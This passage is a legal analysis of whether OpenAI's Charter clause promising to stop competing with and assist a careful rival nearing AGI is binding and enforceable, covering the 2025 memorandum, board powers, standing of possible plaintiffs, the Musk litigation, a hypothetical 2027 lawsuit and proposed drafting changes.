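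On a broader reading, the PBC also has to follow the Charter. The memorandum uses "will" for obligations throughout, such as when it says the PBC "will provide" public reports each year, so "will use" can express an obligation too. The numbered paragraphs also appear under the heading "Representations", meaning statements on which the other side relies, and California agreed not to object to the restructuring in reliance on them. If the PBC had no intention of using the Charter's principles, California relied on something untrue. It would also have been strange for California to bargain for a duty merely to display the Charter, which had been on the website since 2018.

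Delaware's account supports the broader reading. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of the conditions lists the Charter under the commitment on the mission, and describes that commitment as including "the PBC using the principles". Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the same office, who told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". That description suggests OpenAI agreed to more than keeping the Charter online.

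California's emphasis was different. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said that his office had secured concessions on charitable assets, safety and OpenAI staying in California. He did not list the Charter. He may have considered it part of the safety concessions, but the statement does not support the claim that California saw the Charter as a separate gain.

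The broader reading is better because it gives the second half of the sentence some effect and matches what Delaware thought it had obtained. Under that reading, OpenAI would have a duty to use the Charter's principles. But the Charter leaves a great deal to OpenAI's judgement, so OpenAI would not have to stop whenever an outsider thinks the trigger has been met. The table shows where the two readings would lead to different results.

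| What the PBC does | Duty to display | Duty to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the Charter off its website | Breach | Breach |
| Keeps the page up but announces that it will never assist a rival | No breach | Breach |
| Accepts that a rival has met the condition and keeps competing | No breach | Breach |
| Never discusses the clause while a careful rival pulls far ahead | No breach | Probably a breach |
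| Discusses the clause and honestly concludes that the rival is not careful enough | No breach | Probably no breach |

Another difficulty is that the PBC did not sign the memorandum. The parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that became the Foundation. The memorandum is dated 27 October 2025, before the PBC existed. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a page from a company-formation business, Delaware approved the PBC's certificate the next morning. Paragraph 23 limits the memorandum's terms to the parties. If the PBC ignored the Charter, California's complaint under paragraph 4 would therefore be mainly against the Foundation, for not making the company it controls act as the Foundation had said it would.

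### Whether OpenAI can change the Charter by itself

OpenAI controls the website, so it could edit the Charter in minutes. None of the memorandum's paragraphs on approval and notice mentions the Charter.

Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for certain steps, such as changing the article of its certificate that states the mission, amending its corporate governance guidelines, and selling material assets. These approval rights last as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, the special shares that let it appoint the PBC's directors. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to certain steps. The table applies both paragraphs to steps that OpenAI might take to carry out the clause or to escape it.

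| Step | Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mission in the PBC's certificate | Required | Required |
| Merge the PBC with a rival | Probably required | Required if control of the PBC changes |
| Sell a model business to a rival | Required if the assets are material | Not listed unless control changes |
| Supply a rival with computing power under a contract | Not listed | Not listed |
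| Delete the clause from the Charter | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI would have to give California more notice before moving its headquarters out of the state than before deleting the Charter's promise to stop competing.

OpenAI could argue from these omissions that it may revise the Charter as it likes. The drafters knew how to protect a text from change, and they did so for the mission but not for the Charter. They also tied the mission to its wording at a particular date, by describing it "as currently codified" in the Foundation's certificate, but gave only a web address for the Charter. On this argument, the PBC has to publish whatever document is at that address.

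The better argument is that "the OpenAI Charter" means the text as it stood in October 2025. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and paragraph 4 would give California nothing if OpenAI could replace that text with any other. OpenAI could probably correct or update the Charter without a breach, and could certainly publish further principles alongside it, as Altman did in April 2026. Removing the clause would be much harder to defend, because the promise to publish the Charter would mean little if OpenAI could first take out its most important part.

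OpenAI has revised such statements before without needing prior approval. It repeatedly changed the mission in its tax filings, and Fortune (2026) reported that the latest version no longer mentions safety.

The memorandum gives California one chance to hear of a change to the Charter. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must keep the office informed about its progress towards the mission. A plan to delete the clause would seem to belong in those meetings, but their contents are not public. OpenAI could protect the clause more firmly by copying it into the PBC's corporate governance guidelines, because paragraph 7 already requires the Foundation to approve any change to those.

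### The PBC's certificate

The PBC's certificate is the document that most directly binds the company that trains the models. Not For Private Gain found in 2025 that the certificate did not include the stop-and-assist clause, and knew of no amendment by September 2026.

The group is right that, under corporate law, the clause would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC, but a contract could also bind it. The 2025 agreements already use contracts between the Foundation and the PBC to provide for the Safety and Security Committee's approval right and the Foundation's access to the PBC's resources. Another contract could require the PBC to stop competing and assist under stated conditions, and the Foundation could enforce it without amending the certificate.

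Some critics doubt that better documents would change much. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust to protect its purpose. She argues that all three put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, because they need so much capital. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that a general statement of purpose will hold back a company that needs investors. It applies less to a specific obligation to stop under stated conditions, because none of the three structures, as she describes them, includes one.

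### Whether stopping is a safety and security issue

Even without the clause, the certificate could help directors who wanted to honour it, because only the mission counts under its rule on safety and security issues. Paragraph 8 describes the rule as covering issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise" and excluding shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", which would seem to include employees' interests. A decision to stop competing would therefore face a different test depending on whether it counted as a safety or security issue.

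OpenAI put the promise under the Charter's heading "long-term safety", which favours treating it as a safety matter. The rule covers decisions of the PBC's board as well as the committee's, since the paragraph also mentions board decisions "with respect to such matters".

But "related to the OpenAI enterprise" most naturally refers to the safety of OpenAI's own systems, while the clause concerns the safety of the whole race, including a rival's systems. If the speed of the race counted, almost every funding round and product launch would also be a safety issue, and directors would have little left to balance. Not For Private Gain reads the rule as similarly limited. In 2025 it regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions where the mission and commercial interests might conflict, such as lobbying. Lobbying over AI laws can affect safety across the industry, so if it falls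 outside the rule, some ways of leaving the race may too.

On this wording, ending a training run fits the rule better than giving a rival computing power or money. It is doubtful that withdrawing ChatGPT fits, because the product may be safe. So the rule gives directors more protection for stopping than for assisting a rival.

Classifying the decision as a safety issue would not settle it, either. Directors could decide to keep competing or to stop, whether they considered only the mission or balanced every interest. But on a safety issue, they could not openly use the loss to shareholders as a reason to keep competing.

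OpenAI has not published its own interpretation of "safety and security". In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to provide the relevant contract language, confirm that it remains committed to the clause, and describe its preparations for carrying it out. It wanted the answers in the PBC's first annual report on its progress towards the mission. That report had not yet appeared.

### What the Safety and Security Committee could order

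Within the Foundation, the Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over the PBC's work. Paragraph 9 refers to a contract that will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security, including how the PBC develops and deploys models. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A September 2024 resolution of the Foundation's board sets out the committee's authority more fully, but OpenAI has not published it.

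The committee has used these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial in Musk's case in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He also said that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain's review, which reports the testimony, notes that nobody outside the company knows which models these were or why the committee intervened.

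Blocking releases could get OpenAI part of the way to stopping. The committee might conclude that a new flagship model was safe in itself but would push a careful rival into rushing. The wording about risk thresholds suggests that it could refuse the release on that ground, but the phrase "mitigation measures" suggests that it must be responding to a danger from the model. Even if it refused one release after another, the PBC might continue training and using models internally, and a laboratory can build AGI without releasing it. Whether the committee could also halt training depends on how far its approval right over development extends, and the contract that would show this is not public either.

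The agreements give the committee no stated power to order the PBC to assist a rival. An approval right lets the committee refuse what the PBC proposes, but does not let it require steps the PBC has not proposed, such as signing a contract with the rival or lending it staff.

Paragraph 13 comes closer, because it requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A bold board could argue that the Foundation's mission now required it to help a rival, and ask the PBC for researchers to do so. But the paragraph is about supporting the Foundation's own work, and any access to research or intellectual property has to preserve its value, which handing trade secrets to a competitor would not do. The argument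 is strongest for lending safety researchers and weakest for handing over model weights.

The Foundation's surest way to make the PBC assist a rival would be to replace the PBC's directors with people willing to do it. That requires a decision by the Foundation's whole board, and most of its members would be voting on their own seats on the PBC's board.

The Foundation would also need people who could judge how close a rival was. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the committee's members are part-time directors. At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may not reflect his view of the Foundation's oversight. But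 a board that saw itself mainly as a grantmaker would be unlikely to order its company to stop competing.

### The Charter as a web page

By itself, the Charter has the least legal force of any of these documents. OpenAI made its promise to the world at large, and no rival gave anything in return, so a rival would struggle to enforce the promise as a contract.

Public statements can still create legal trouble if they mislead people. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not the memorandum. OpenAI's assurances described what it was doing at the time, so evidence could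 show whether they were true. Because the stop-and-assist clause is about what OpenAI would do in future, it would be misleading only if OpenAI did not intend to keep it, which would be much harder to prove without internal documents.

A legislature can also give legal force to a company's published policy, as California has done with one of OpenAI's. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, and according to Not For Private Gain, the company risks penalties under that law if it breaks the framework. If OpenAI added the stop-and-assist clause to the framework, breaking the clause would probably carry the same penalties. So far, OpenAI has left its firmest commitments to stop out of the framework. Not For Private Gain found that the 2026 framework omits a policy from OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework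 of halting further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks.

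## Who could enforce the clause, and what a court could order

Even if paragraph 4 obliges the PBC to follow the Charter, a court can enforce that obligation only if the person or body suing has standing, meaning the right to bring the claim. OpenAI made its promise to humanity as a whole, which gives nobody in particular standing. The attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf and the Foundation's board can act without going to court, but everyone else has a narrower claim or none.

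| Enforcer | Claim or power | Right to act | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Breach of the 2025 agreements or of charity law | Clear | Proving breach of a vague promise | Order against the Foundation |
| The Foundation's board | Replacing PBC directors | Clear, without a court | Most members also sit on the PBC's board | A PBC board willing to stop |
| One Foundation director | Inspecting records, perhaps suing | Clear for records only | One vote in eleven | Information and a recorded dissent |
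| PBC shareholders | Directors gave the mission too little weight | 2% of the shares, or less after a listing | Winning would probably cost them money | Order to reconsider |
| Donors | Breach of a charitable trust | Only if the gift carried the condition | Time limits, and gifts older than the clause | Return of money or an injunction |
| Employees | A promise that led them to take the job | Their own loss only | Few lost money | Damages |
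| Regulators of misleading statements | Deceiving customers or investors | Clear | The promise concerns the future | Penalty or correction |
| General public | None | None | No individual harm | Petition to an attorney general |

### The two attorneys general

California's simplest claim would be that the Foundation broke its agreement. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), both sides accept the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court, so the Foundation could not object to being sued there. California could ask that court to declare what paragraph 4 requires and to order the Foundation to comply.

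It could also sue under charity law, because the memorandum reserves the attorney general's other rights. Not For Private Gain explains that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed people to the PBC's board who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. The state would sue the Foundation's directors for tolerating the PBC's conduct. Delaware could bring a similar case, and its attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

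OpenAI could still dispute how far the California office's authority reaches and whether California or Delaware law applies. It mentioned both disputes in a footnote to its May 2025 letter but declined to argue them while it was cooperating with both offices. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, and the memorandum uses Delaware law as the standard for the directors' duties. A San Francisco judge might therefore have to decide much of the case under Delaware law.

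California's most drastic option is to reopen the restructuring. The state agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given it accurate information and left out nothing important. If emails showed that OpenAI had already decided in October 2025 never to carry out the clause, they would put that condition in doubt. But a judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors had bought shares in the new company, and more reluctant after each funding round.

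The state would also have to pay any experts it hired to estimate how close a rival is to AGI. The Foundation must reimburse California for experts who review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control, but not for this work.

### The Foundation's directors

The Foundation's board could replace the PBC's directors with people willing to stop competing, without having to prove a breach. A majority is six of its eleven members. All but two, Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the PBC's board, so at least four of those who sit on both boards would have to vote to remove themselves or their fellow PBC directors.

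Shareholders could resist only briefly. Given the stakes held at closing, they would have needed the votes of Microsoft or the Foundation to reach the two-thirds required to remove a director. Even with Microsoft's help, they could remove only a third of the board in twelve months, and the Foundation alone would choose the replacements.

A single director has less power but could still make the clause harder to ignore. Delaware law lets directors inspect a corporation's records for purposes related to their position. Kolter can also attend the PBC's board meetings as an observer, and he receives any information its board gets on AGI safety. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, so a worried member could raise the clause there. It is less clear whether one director could sue the others on the Foundation's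 behalf.

### PBC shareholders

Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how the PBC's directors balance the mission against other interests. At a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

OpenAI's planned listing would greatly lower this threshold. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports a funding round valuing the company at $1.25 trillion and a listing planned for 2027. At that valuation, 2% is worth about $25 billion, which very few investors hold. After a listing, a campaign group or a wealthy former employee could qualify with $2 million in shares.

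The claim would still be weak. The clause is not in the PBC's certificate, so shareholders would have to argue that the board gave the mission too little weight, and the statute protects informed, disinterested decisions that a sensible person might approve. Most shareholders would also lose money if OpenAI stopped competing. A listing would make it just as easy for investors who wanted OpenAI to keep competing to sue a board that honoured the clause, particularly if the board gave a rival help that it could not defend as a safety measure.

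### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

Donors to a charity normally lose control over the money they give. A donor has a stronger position if the gift created a charitable trust, in which the recipient accepts money for a specific purpose and must keep to it. Musk's lawsuit depended on whether his gifts to OpenAI had created such a trust, and it has come closest to testing whether a private person can enforce OpenAI's founding promises.

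Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused his request for an immediate order blocking the company's restructuring. She found some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive", but also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up".

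Fortune (2025) reported that the judge offered a quick trial that autumn and strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block the restructuring if Musk proved that his donations had created a trust.

In January 2026 she sent the case to trial. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* rejected OpenAI's request to dismiss claims of breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud and unjust enrichment. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she let Musk sue as a donor even though he had given $38 million through an intermediary.

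She also described the terms Musk said he had attached to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit, and called these purposes "consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission". She probably meant the certificate of incorporation, not the Charter, because the 2015 certificate mentions open source, whereas in the Charter OpenAI says that it expects to publish less of its research. Neither term concerns stopping competition.

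Before the trial, the judge separated liability from remedies and gave the jury only an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI called two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, who saw no problem with the for-profit arm. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes testimony that the arm had "generated value for the non-profit". OpenAI would no doubt make this argument again in a case about the clause, but it would be irrelevant there, because the promise to stop competing does not depend on whether competing enriches the nonprofit.

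On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk argued that he did not understand OpenAI's transformation until 2023, and OpenAI replied that someone so closely involved in its early workings should have known sooner.

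The judge accepted the finding. Under the verdict form, jurors skipped the remaining questions once they found a claim late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. They also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defence that Musk's attempts to hire its staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

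Musk said he would appeal. A Chinese-language review on Mondaq, written after 10 August, reports that he had asked for a separate final judgment on these claims, which he needed because his antitrust claims were still pending. When it was written, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal from that summer in a different case, over trade secrets.

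The judge has suggested that any appeal by Musk may be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's verdict was advisory, and the law professor Shari Diamond says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The judge has also appointed a mediator, and a settlement would leave the question of OpenAI's purpose unanswered.

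The case suggests that donors might be able to enforce the clause, but the route looks narrow. A donor would have to show that OpenAI accepted the money on condition that it would stop competing and assist. Nobody who gave before April 2018 could have relied on the clause, because OpenAI had not yet published it. A new donor could write the condition into a gift, but the Foundation could decline the money.

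Donors could also run out of time to sue. If a court decided that Altman's April 2026 principles had put the public on notice that OpenAI was abandoning the clause, a three-year limit would expire in April 2029, perhaps before any rival had come close to AGI.

### Employees

Former employees filed a brief supporting Musk in 2025, and OpenAI quoted it in its letter to California's attorney general a few weeks later. The brief called nonprofit control "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent" and a "fundamental safeguard" against OpenAI straying from its mission. OpenAI used these words to defend the structure it had created in 2019. They also help its critics, since they suggest that people took jobs at OpenAI partly because of its public commitments. The quoted passages concern the nonprofit's control of the business and do not mention the clause.

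An employee who joined because of the clause could argue that OpenAI should compensate them for relying on it. They would need to show that OpenAI made them a clear promise that affected their decision, and that they lost something as a result, such as a better offer elsewhere. Many employees received shares that became very valuable, so few could show a loss. A successful claim would lead to damages for that employee but would not stop a training run.

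Employees would matter more as witnesses than as plaintiffs. They could testify about whether managers ever discussed the clause, which is the evidence an attorney general would most need.

### Regulators and the public

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. On 14 October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. That investigation could show how OpenAI's public assurances compare with its conduct, but the clause is not among the subjects listed. Any case over the clause would also be harder because the promise concerns future conduct.

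Securities regulators may have more influence, because a company selling shares to the public has to describe its significant risks, and a standing promise to stop competing with a successful rival looks like one. OpenAI could tell investors that it considers the promise binding, which would help the attorneys general enforce it, or that it does not, which would give California a reason to act. It could also leave the clause out of its disclosures on the ground that a rival is unlikely to meet the condition. If one did, investors who had bought shares without a warning could sue.

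Ordinary members of the public cannot sue, because they have no claim that differs from anyone else's. They can ask an attorney general to act, as a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations did in California in April 2025. Within a month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI was under other pressures at the time, so the petition may not have been decisive.

### When a court overrules a charity's directors

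In most of these cases, the claim would be that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty of obedience. A judge would normally defer to them if they honestly thought that competing served the mission, but would defer less if they had a personal interest in the choice.

*Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999) shows that this deference has limits. The hospital's board wanted to sell its main site and spend the proceeds on outpatient centres. A New York court refused to approve the sale, partly because the board had decided to sell before it properly considered the hospital's mission, then redefined the mission to suit the sale. The case suggests that a court would closely examine a decision that a board justified only after making it. But New York law required the hospital to get approval for the sale, so the hospital had to justify it. OpenAI doesn't need approval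 to keep competing, so the attorney general would have to prove that the directors were wrong.

### A lawsuit in 2027

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a rival with a good safety record announces that it is a year from AGI. Neither of OpenAI's boards discusses the clause, and in May the PBC starts training its next flagship model. In June California sues the Foundation in San Francisco, asking the court to declare that the clause applies and to order the Foundation to make the PBC stop competing and assist the rival.

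To decide whether the PBC breached the memorandum, the judge would have to choose between the two readings of paragraph 4. If the PBC only has to display the Charter, the claim under the memorandum would fail, and California would have to rely on charity law. If the PBC has to follow the Charter, California would have a good argument, because a board that never discussed the clause can hardly have followed it.

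The Foundation would then argue that the condition is too vague for anyone to tell whether the rival has met it. The rival may be trying to raise money, and its claim to be a year away is a prediction with no probability attached. OpenAI might also claim to be as close. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of that year. If OpenAI claimed to have built AGI already, the clause could no longer apply to any rival.

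California could answer that last argument by holding OpenAI to the Charter's definition of AGI. The state would have more trouble proving that the rival had a better-than-even chance, but it might not have to. Courts generally require a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly. The judge could therefore find that the Foundation should have made sure the PBC considered the clause, without deciding what the PBC should have concluded.

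Courts defer to a board's decisions, but in this example the Foundation's board had made none. It would probably meet soon after the lawsuit began and resolve that the rival did not qualify. California would compare this with the New York hospital's belated reasoning, and point out that most of the directors also sat on the board of the company that would lose by ceasing to compete. If the board had asked outside experts in March, recorded their advice and found the rival's safeguards inadequate, California would probably lose.

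California might run out of time even if its arguments were good. Musk's case took about 21 months from its filing in August 2024 to the verdict, although the judge had offered an expedited trial. At that pace, California would get a verdict in March 2029, a year after the rival expected to build AGI. It would therefore need a preliminary injunction, an order that protects a party's position until trial. Musk failed to get one because he could not show that he was likely to win. California would face the same difficulty if it asked the court to halt training, but it could reasonably hope for an order requiring the Foundation's board to consider the clause within, say, 30 days.

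### Why a court would probably not order assistance

A judge who found a breach would be much more likely to order a reasoned board decision, or a report on how OpenAI had applied the clause, than to order OpenAI to assist the rival. OpenAI left the form of assistance to "case-by-case agreements", so the judge would have to invent the terms of a contract. The rival would not be a party to the lawsuit and could refuse the help. Courts also do not normally force people to work for a particular employer, so a judge could not simply transfer OpenAI's researchers to the rival. Someone would have to supervise the arrangement for years, and competition law might forbid parts of it.

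An order requiring the board to decide and report avoids these problems. The judge can set a deadline, list the questions the board must answer and check whether it has answered them.

*Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974) is a useful precedent for this kind of order. A federal judge found that directors of a Washington hospital had failed to supervise its money, much of which was held at banks with ties to some of the directors. The patients who sued wanted the directors removed. The judge instead ordered the board to adopt a written investment policy, made directors disclose their links with financial firms and required new directors to read his opinion.

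Judge Gonzalez Rogers was inclined to block OpenAI's entire restructuring if Musk proved his case, which suggests that courts can order drastic remedies. But blocking a transaction is a prohibition, and a judge can easily tell whether a company has obeyed it. For the same reason, a court could more plausibly order OpenAI not to start a particular training run than order it to assist another project.

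The facts could also be much worse for OpenAI than in the example. Suppose the minutes showed that the PBC's directors agreed a rival had met the condition but decided to keep competing because stopping would cost too much revenue. The directors would have made no judgement about the mission that deserved deference, and a court might then order OpenAI to stop competing, at least until trial. The court would probably do no more about assistance than tell OpenAI to negotiate in good faith.

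If a court ordered a reasoned decision, the board might write up its reasons in a week and keep competing. But it would have to say who estimated the rival's chances and why it considered the rival careless. California could test those answers against internal documents, and directors who doubted them would have to decide whether to sign.

OpenAI could also agree in a settlement to more than a judge would impose, such as an independent monitor or specific help for the rival. The 2025 agreements came from negotiation too. A company preparing to sell shares to the public would have good reason to settle such a lawsuit quickly.

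### Drafting changes that would make the clause enforceable

The easiest improvement needs no new legal text. OpenAI could grant Not For Private Gain's September 2026 request and explain in the PBC's first annual report how it would put the clause into practice. A court could use that explanation as evidence of what OpenAI thinks it promised. A clear answer matters because even the group has described the commitment in two ways. It wrote in the request that the agreements require the PBC to "adopt" the Charter, but recorded in its compliance table a commitment to publish it.

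More durable changes would deal with the defects that would trouble California in the 2027 example.

| Defect | Change | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judges its own case | A named panel decides whether a rival qualifies | The panel needs confidential information from rivals |
| No measure of closeness | A set probability within a set period, and a set lead over OpenAI | A rival could exaggerate its progress |
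| OpenAI can ignore or edit the clause quietly | Notice to both attorneys general and the public | Notice could reveal a rival's secrets |
| No agreed form of help | A standard contract, written in advance | The rival might want other terms |
| The clause does not clearly bind the PBC | A place in the PBC's certificate | Shareholders would have to approve it |

OpenAI could name a panel of assessors and adapt the protocols it wrote for its embedded assessors, which include cooling-off periods. The panel might have five members, two chosen by the Foundation directors who don't sit on the PBC's board, two by the attorneys general and one by the other four members. OpenAI would accept the panel's finding unless a majority of those Foundation directors rejected it in writing. This would keep the decision away from people with a duty to the PBC's shareholders.

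The clause could apply when, for two consecutive quarters, the panel's median estimate gave a rival more than a 50% chance of building AGI within two years and put that chance at least ten percentage points above OpenAI's. These numbers are only examples. The ten-point gap would settle what "before we do" means when laboratories are level, and requiring two quarters would guard against an exaggerated announcement. The panel could use the capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed on 30 November as one source of evidence, although OpenAI's preferred measure is hard to compare between laboratories. Even an imperfect threshold would be easier to enforce than "comes close", as long as the panel could also trigger the clause below it for a stated safety reason.

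OpenAI could promise to give both attorneys general 21 days' notice before changing the Charter, the same notice California receives before a change of control. It could also promise to tell them within ten days whenever the panel found that a rival had met the condition. The public notice could leave out the rival's technical information.

OpenAI could publish a standard contract in advance. Under it, OpenAI would send the rival safety researchers who volunteer to move, sell it a set amount of computing power at the market price, and be free to compete again after a set date. The rival would have to admit outside assessors and use part of the help for safety work. OpenAI could also ask the Department of Justice to review the contract beforehand. A judge would then have terms to enforce instead of having to write them.

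The PBC could put the clause in the article of its certificate that states its mission. Changing the clause would then require the Foundation's written approval. A shareholder suing over a breach might also avoid the 2% threshold, because the claim would concern a specific obligation rather than the directors' balancing of interests.

With these changes, the panel in the 2027 dispute would take its first reading in March and its second in June, and OpenAI would notify the attorneys general in early July. If the PBC kept training, California would sue over a finding that already existed. The judge would still have to consider competition law and any written objection from the Foundation-only directors, but could order OpenAI to offer the standard contract without deciding how close anyone was to AGI.

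OpenAI could most easily make the change to its certificate before its shares are listed. Shareholders normally have to vote on such an amendment, and the Foundation held only 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed. Before a listing, OpenAI could seek support from Microsoft and a limited number of large investors. Afterwards, it would have to ask public shareholders to approve a clause that might require their company to stop competing.
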